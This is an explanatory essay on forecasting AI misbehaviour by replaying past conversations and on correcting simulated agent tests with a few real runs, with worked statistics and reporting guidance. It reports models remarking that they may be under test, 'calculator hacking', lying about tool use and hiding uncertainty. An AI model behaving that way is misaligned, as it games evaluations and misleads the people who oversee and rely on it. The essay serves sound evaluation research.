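Oddly, the model's outputs mentioned the possibility of a test less often in the replay than in real use. A commenter on Williams and colleagues' forum post thinks this is because tools fail or files change unexpectedly in real use, which prompts such remarks. If so, a replay with perfectly working tools would be too smooth to match real use.

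The comparison used GPT-5.2's own earlier conversations, so these figures don't test whether a model notices that the previous answers don't sound like its own. That might happen in a forecast, where the new model continues a conversation in which another model wrote those answers.

### Public conversations

Outsiders can't repeat the study because the conversations are private. To test how well outsiders could forecast with public data, the team replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for free access to two older models. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Forecasts from the public data correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

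*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines where such forecasts fail. About 67% of the conversations in its sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. For six kinds of misbehaviour that mostly arise when a model does longer work with tools, the forecast errors were about 37 times as large as for other kinds. Still, the old conversations revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at roughly its real rate, although no one had written them with that fault in mind.

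Outside researchers usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error across the misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but it made forecasts of concealed uncertainty about three times worse. Without the reasoning, a grader can't easily tell whether the model was uncertain and didn't say so.

Sheahan and Carroll also used the public conversations to rank 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. To check whether the judge favoured OpenAI's models, they repeated the ranking with another OpenAI model as the judge, and only five of the 105 pairs of models changed order. However, the two judges could share the same bias.

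### What the forecasts can't cover

OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a service that handles ten million messages a day could have 50 failures a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed ones. Testers still need to look for such failures deliberately.

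The study also ran an automated audit of 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations to look for new kinds of misbehaviour that had been missed, and found none. The team concludes that no new kind occurs in more than about three conversations per 100,000, assuming the audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times. The evidence for that assumption is thin. The audit did find calculator hacking in a replay of GPT-5.1, but that was the only new misbehaviour there to find, and it was fairly common.

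Old conversations can't contain requests that people will make only after a model can do something new. For example, users may trust a much more capable model with work they never gave its predecessor.

Some forecasts never get checked. If a replay predicts serious misbehaviour and the developer withholds or retrains the model, there will be no real use of that version to compare with the forecast. The published record will then consist mostly of models that looked safe enough to release, so it will provide little evidence of how often the method raises false alarms.

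OpenAI has continued to use the method. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it replayed recent GPT-5.4 conversations to estimate how often the new model would produce forbidden content. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that replaying more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many warnings of serious misalignment with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that seeing no failures in the company's tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

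No other laboratory seems to have published forecasts of this kind along with the later results. Ahlqvist and colleagues, whose team included researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, compared simulated tests with real transcripts to measure how realistic the tests looked, not to predict a rate. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have checked its forecasts, and doing so would require access to the private conversations.

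### Whether a good record justifies trust in the next forecast

Even if the repaired replay forecasts the next three releases well, a sceptic could say that this proves nothing about the fourth, which will have a new model and new users. If the sceptic is right, we learn only about the past by checking forecasts.

Some philosophers of simulation argue that we can trust a method whose steps we can't follow if it is reliable, meaning that it usually gives correct results. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended such a view in 2018, calling it "computational reliabilism". They count a method's history of successes and failures, verification and validation, robustness analysis and expert knowledge as evidence of its reliability. People trust digital thermometers on similar grounds, though few could explain how they work.

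This answers the sceptic only if the new case is of the same kind as the old ones, and it is often unclear which kind that is. A developer forecasting some misuse of a web browser could look at the record for all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, where the typical error is a factor of 1.5, or only at the record for faults that involve tools. The narrower record gives her little idea of what to expect, because for GPT-5.4 the forecast for lying about tools was almost exact and the one for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21. Epistemologists call this the generality problem, and it affects every account that bases trust on reliability.

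The record is also short. It covers three releases, all by OpenAI, and only one had forecasts that the team froze before seeing the results. The 60 forecasts are not 60 independent tests, because they share the same software and grader. When OpenAI repairs the software, the old record applies to a method the company no longer uses.

If the developer knows that the large errors came from the replay's simulated environment, she can test a repair without waiting for the next release. She can replay the current model on its own recent conversations and compare the results with its known rates of misbehaviour in real use. She can repeat this before every forecast, separately for each kind of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking would have stood out in such a check if GPT-5.2's replay had also produced far fewer cases than its real use. The check could still miss an error that appears only when the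 new model starts using a tool in a way the old one never did.

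## Correcting simulated results with a few real ones

A designer who compares a simulation with real use can measure the simulation's error and use it to correct her other simulated results. Suppose the retailer has run 1,000 tasks in simulation and can let her agent handle only 100 real chats. She could rely on the real chats alone, which are trustworthy but few, or use them to correct the simulated success rate.

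*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many easily produced predictions. For example, a program can classify a million photographs of galaxies while people check a few hundred. In a simulated test, the simulated runs are the predictions. For a simple average, the idea is much older and is known to survey statisticians as the difference estimator.

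### The estimate and its error

The retailer needs n paired tasks, each with a simulated and a real result, and N other tasks with only a simulated result. The corrected success rate is

estimate = S_N + (R_n − S_n)

where S_N is the simulated success rate on the N tasks, and R_n and S_n are the real and simulated success rates on the paired tasks. The part in brackets is the correction. The variance of the estimate is

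variance = Var(R − S)/n + Var(S)/N

where R is 1 if the agent succeeds at a task in reality and 0 if it fails, and S is the same for the simulation. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and the 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error.

In an invented example, the agent succeeds in 76% of the 1,000 simulated tasks. On the 100 paired tasks, it succeeds in 74% of simulated runs and 62% of real ones. The simulated rate is therefore 12 percentage points too high on the paired tasks, so the corrected estimate is 76 − 12, or 64%.

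The precision of this estimate depends on how many tasks have different results in simulation and reality, as well as on the 12-point gap. Suppose that, of the 100 tasks run in both, the agent succeeds at 20 only in simulation and at 8 only in reality. The results then differ on 28% of tasks, so Var(R − S) is 0.28 − 0.12², or 0.2656. Var(S) is 0.76 × 0.24, or 0.1824. The standard error is √(0.2656/100 + 0.1824/1,000), or 5.3 percentage points. Using only the 100 real runs would give √(0.62 × 0.38/100), or 4.9 points, so adding the 1,000 simulated runs makes the retailer's estimate less precise.

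If the split is 13 and 1 instead, the average difference is still 12 points, but the standard error falls to 3.8 points.

| | Weak agreement | Close agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that succeed in both | 54 | 61 |
| Only in simulation | 20 | 13 |
| Only in reality | 8 | 1 |
| In neither | 18 | 25 |
| Standard error, real runs alone | 4.9 points | 4.9 points |
| Standard error, full correction | 5.3 points | 3.8 points |
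| Standard error, weighted correction | 4.5 points | 3.6 points |

A simulation that is 12 points too optimistic can therefore still be useful, as long as its error is consistent. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026), when real runs are a small fraction of the total, there is a gain only if Var(S) is less than twice the covariance of R and S. If simulated and real results vary by about the same amount, their correlation must be above roughly 0.5. The correlation is 0.38 in the weak case and 0.71 in the close one.

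Running more simulations can't make up for poor agreement. Even with a million simulated tasks, the standard error in the close case would fall only from 3.8 to 3.5 points, because nearly all of that error comes from the 100 pairs.

### Giving the simulation less weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, prevent the loss by applying only part of the correction. It helps to rewrite the estimate so that it starts from the real runs:

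estimate = R_n + w × (S_N − S_n)

With a weight w of 1 this is the same estimate as before, and with a weight of 0 it is just the real success rate. The best weight is

w = Cov(R, S) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(S))

In the weak case, the covariance is 0.54 − 0.74 × 0.62, or about 0.081, and the weight is 0.40. The estimate becomes 62.8% with a standard error of 4.5 points, slightly smaller than the error from the real runs alone. In the close case, the weight is 0.75, the estimate is 63.5% and the standard error is 3.6 points.

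The 100 real runs then give about as much precision as 115 would alone in the weak case and 185 in the close one. With large samples, the weighted estimate is at least as precise as one from the real runs alone, but with small samples the retailer may misjudge the weight. Song and colleagues cite a result for normally distributed data that the correlation must exceed 1/√(n − 2) to improve precision, where n is the number of pairs. This threshold is 0.10 for 100 pairs and 0.24 for 20.

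Even a perfect simulation would not agree with reality on every task, because the agent's behaviour varies from run to run. Suppose the agent has the same chance of success at each task in simulation as in reality, and these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The correlation between one simulated and one real run is only a third, so adding one simulated run per task makes 100 real runs as informative as at most about 113. If the retailer runs each task ten times in simulation and uses the average, this rises to as many as 138. The limit is 150, however many times she repeats the simulation. If every task were equally hard, the simulation would not help at all, because its results could not be used to predict which tasks will fail.

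### What has to be true

The retailer could get her pairs from a trial on the help line. Out of 1,100 incoming chats, she picks 100 at random for the new agent and has her staff answer the rest. Afterwards she turns all 1,100 requests into simulated tasks. The 100 requests that the agent handled then have both real and simulated results, and the other 1,000 have only simulated ones.

Correcting simulated results with a few real ones lets a company make fewer assumptions about its simulation. The simulated customers can be too polite, and the simulated tools can accept mistakes that real ones would reject, because the correction accounts for any effect on the average result. Even the scoring of simulated runs can be crude, provided that staff judge the real runs properly. However, if the real runs use paid participants, the corrected results estimate how the system performs with paid participants,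 not the company's own customers.

The sampling premise becomes more important. The paired tasks have to be drawn at random from the same pool as the rest, and that pool has to represent the target. If staff pass the agent only chats that look easy, the 100 pairs provide little evidence about the simulation's error on hard ones. If the 1,000 tasks come from τ-bench and the pairs from the retailer's shop, the correction mixes two populations. Losing real results can also make the sample unrepresentative. For example, if staff leave out customers who closed the chat in annoyance, both the corrected estimate and the one from real runs alone will be too high.

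The correction also becomes unreliable if the retailer has already used the same paired results to improve the simulation. Suppose she revises the simulated customer's prompt until the simulation reproduces the 100 real outcomes. The gap between simulated and real results shrinks on those tasks but may not shrink on the other 1,000, in which case her correction will be too small and her margin of error too narrow. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping. She can avoid it by using one batch of pairs to revise the prompt and another to make the correction.

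A subtler version of this problem can arise when she writes the simulated tasks. A summary of a chat that the agent handled may include details that came up only because the agent asked for them. The summaries for the other 1,000 chats would lack these details, so the simulation would be easier or harder for the paired chats than for the rest. Whoever writes the summaries should use the same kind of material for every chat, such as the customer's opening message and order history, and shouldn't know how the chat ended.

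Song and colleagues warn that researchers usually can't confirm from the data whether the samples are comparable or the predictions independent. Unlike most researchers, a designer can make both true by drawing the pairs at random and freezing the simulation before seeing the real results.

### Robots and a few real trials

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test robot arms. Real trials are slow because somebody has to put the objects back each time. The team collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a three-dimensional model of each from a photograph. The arm could then pick up the same object in reality and in a simulator.

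One control program had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and the team tested how well it handled other objects. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With 60 objects tested both ways and 700 tested only in simulation, the 90% confidence interval for the average score was 0.16 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. Adding the simulations reduced the number of real trials needed for the same precision by more than 25%. For a more general program, tested with objects in four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%.

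When the team left out the hardest starting position, the correlation for the same program dropped to about −0.05 and the simulation saved nothing. The simulator was just as realistic, but much of its agreement with reality had apparently come from showing that this position was harder than the others, and it couldn't predict the smaller differences that remained.

To reduce chance disagreement, the team also ran the simulator from 20 slightly different positions for each of the robot's real starting positions and averaged the scores.

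The assumption that the real objects and the additional simulated ones were random samples of the same population held only approximately. The additional objects came from a public collection of three-dimensional models, because no large set of real objects with matching models existed. The team removed models unlike any of the real objects, but this doesn't make the assumption true. The savings measure the gain in precision, which is useful only if the two sets are similar enough.

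### Language models as research participants

Psychologists and social scientists face a similar choice when they use language models to answer surveys or take part in experiments. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) distinguish replacing people with models from correcting the models' answers with some human ones. Researchers who replace people usually first show that the model's answers resemble human answers in a related study. Hullman and colleagues consider this acceptable for exploring ideas but not for confirming them.

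Their main reason is that a model can be accurate on average and still mislead. They cite a simulation in which predictions were right 90% of the time, but using them in place of human data biased the result by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when the errors are related to what is being studied. If simulated customers overstate success for one group of speakers and understate it for another, the average may be accurate while the estimated difference between the groups is wrong.

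In a comparison with 156 published experiments, the models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people. Counting only the successes would have made the models seem much better substitutes for people than they were.

Correcting the models' answers avoids this bias, but the gains so far are small. One study added 100,000 predicted decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions. Another study used 100 human responses to each of two large surveys and gained up to 14%. These gains are similar to the one in the retailer's weak case, where adding simulated runs made 100 real runs as informative as 115.

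Better models may raise these figures, but only so far, because people's answers are partly unpredictable, and the same person may answer the same question differently a few weeks later. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether a researcher who has enough human data to estimate the model's bias would be just as happy with the human data alone. For a gain of 13%, the answer will often be yes, but it may be no if each real run is expensive, as with robots.

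A model's average error is a poor guide to whether adding its simulated results to real ones would help. In Wang and Hu's study of whether people rely on an AI's answer, one large model's reliance rates were off by 30.9 points on average, but they ranked the 15 situations much as people's rates did, with a rank correlation of 0.87. A correction could remove the 30.9-point error. However, the correlation is between averages for whole groups, and much of it probably arises because both people and the model relied more on confident answers. The gain from adding the model's results would depend on how well it predicts individual decisions.

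Several proposals limit such mixed designs. *Large Language Models* (2024) recommends collecting at least some human responses, so that simulated participants "amplify, rather than fully replace" people. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) allows researchers to use a model's estimates only after they have calibrated the model and shown that its results match people's within a margin fixed in advance. It does not allow the estimates to be used for safety-critical claims without independent human validation.

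### Safety factors

Reid and colleagues propose a simpler adjustment, multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. If the agent breaks the refund policy in 1% of simulated chats and the factor is 5, the retailer plans for 5%. They suggest a small factor for a well-validated simulation of a constrained setting and a larger one for a complex setting.

The factor is most useful for rare failures, where the paired correction works badly. If the real failure rate is 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 real runs will contain no failures. The correction can even give a negative failure rate. If the agent fails in 3% of the 1,000 simulated tasks, in 4% of the simulated runs on the paired tasks, and in none of the real runs, the corrected rate is 3% − 4% = −1%.

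But the retailer can't choose between a factor of 2 and a factor of 20 from her confidence in the simulation alone. She could justify a number with a record of earlier tests that measured both the simulated and the real rate. The median ratio between them would be too small, because half of the cases would exceed it. If she has 19 past ratios and the new case is like a random draw from the same group, there is a 5% chance that the new ratio will be larger than all of them, so the largest past ratio is a defensible factor.

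OpenAI's replay forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, but one was too low by a factor of 21. A developer who multiplied every forecast by 21 to allow for an error that large would reject many models that were safe enough. A correction factor based on one kind of failure may also be wrong for another, so it should be based on past forecasts and results for similar agents, tools and failures.

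Multiplying a rate of zero by the correction factor also leaves it at zero. If the agent never reveals an address in 1,000 independent simulated runs, the retailer should instead multiply the upper limit of 0.3% by the factor, which gives 1.5% for a factor of 5. This still doesn't account for failures that the simulation can't produce, because no factor would be large enough.

### Choosing the real runs

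The safest way to choose the real runs is to draw them at random from the requests the agent will face. Testers may prefer tasks that failed in simulation because these look more interesting. They can favor those tasks if they know each task's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly, but doing so can waste runs.

In the weak case, the agent succeeded in reality at 73% of the tasks it had passed in simulation (54 of 74) and at 31% of those it had failed (8 of 26). Suppose the retailer instead tests 50 passes and 50 failures. Simulated passes make up 76% of all tasks and failures 24%, so her estimate is 0.76 × 73% + 0.24 × 31%, or about 63%. The standard error is 5.1 points, compared with 4.5 for a random draw with the weighted correction, because half of her real runs go to a quarter of the tasks. The best split is about 75 passes and 25 failures, close to what a random draw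 would give.

Some kinds of task deserve extra real runs. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) recommends assigning more human respondents to the questions on which people's answers vary most after accounting for the model's predictions. Researchers can estimate this variation from past surveys. If the retailer's earlier pairs show that the simulation predicts cancellations well and exchanges badly, she can use more of her real runs on exchanges.

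If the retailer uses paid participants, she should have more than one group do the same tasks, as Zhou and colleagues did, before she judges a calibration error. She should also collect new pairs after any change to the agent that could affect how customers respond.

### What to report

If the retailer publishes N, the simulated success rate on those tasks, and the four counts for the pairs (success in both, only in simulation, only in reality, and in neither), a reader can check the correction by recalculating the estimate, the weight and the standard error. The retailer should also report the result from the real runs alone, to show what the simulation added.

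For the premises, she could publish the following:

| Premise | What to report |
|---|---|
| Execution | Faults found in a random sample of transcripts; runs excluded, with reasons; results for the correct solutions and for an agent that does nothing |
| Sampling | Where the tasks came from; how she drew the real runs, and each task's chance of selection; real runs that went missing; results by type of request |
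| User | The model and full instructions behind the simulated customers; whether the real users were customers or paid participants, and how she recruited them |
| Environment | Known differences between the simulated and real tools; software versions and dates; time and step limits |
| Same behaviour | The agent's version, prompt and tools in both settings; how often its reasoning mentioned a test; whether staff approved its actions |
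| Scoring | The exact rule or the judge's instructions; how often staff agreed with it on passes and on failures |

She should also state the target, the period covered and the date she froze the simulation. If she tried several prompts for the simulated customer, she should say how many she tried and which pairs she used to choose between them.

Customers' chats are private, so a tester may be unable to publish the transcripts. She can still release an anonymized row for each task, listing the type of request, the simulated results, any real result and the task's chance of being selected for a real test. A retailer who gets more exchange requests could then reweight the results for her own shop, and a reader who doubts the scoring would know which verdicts an independent reviewer should check.
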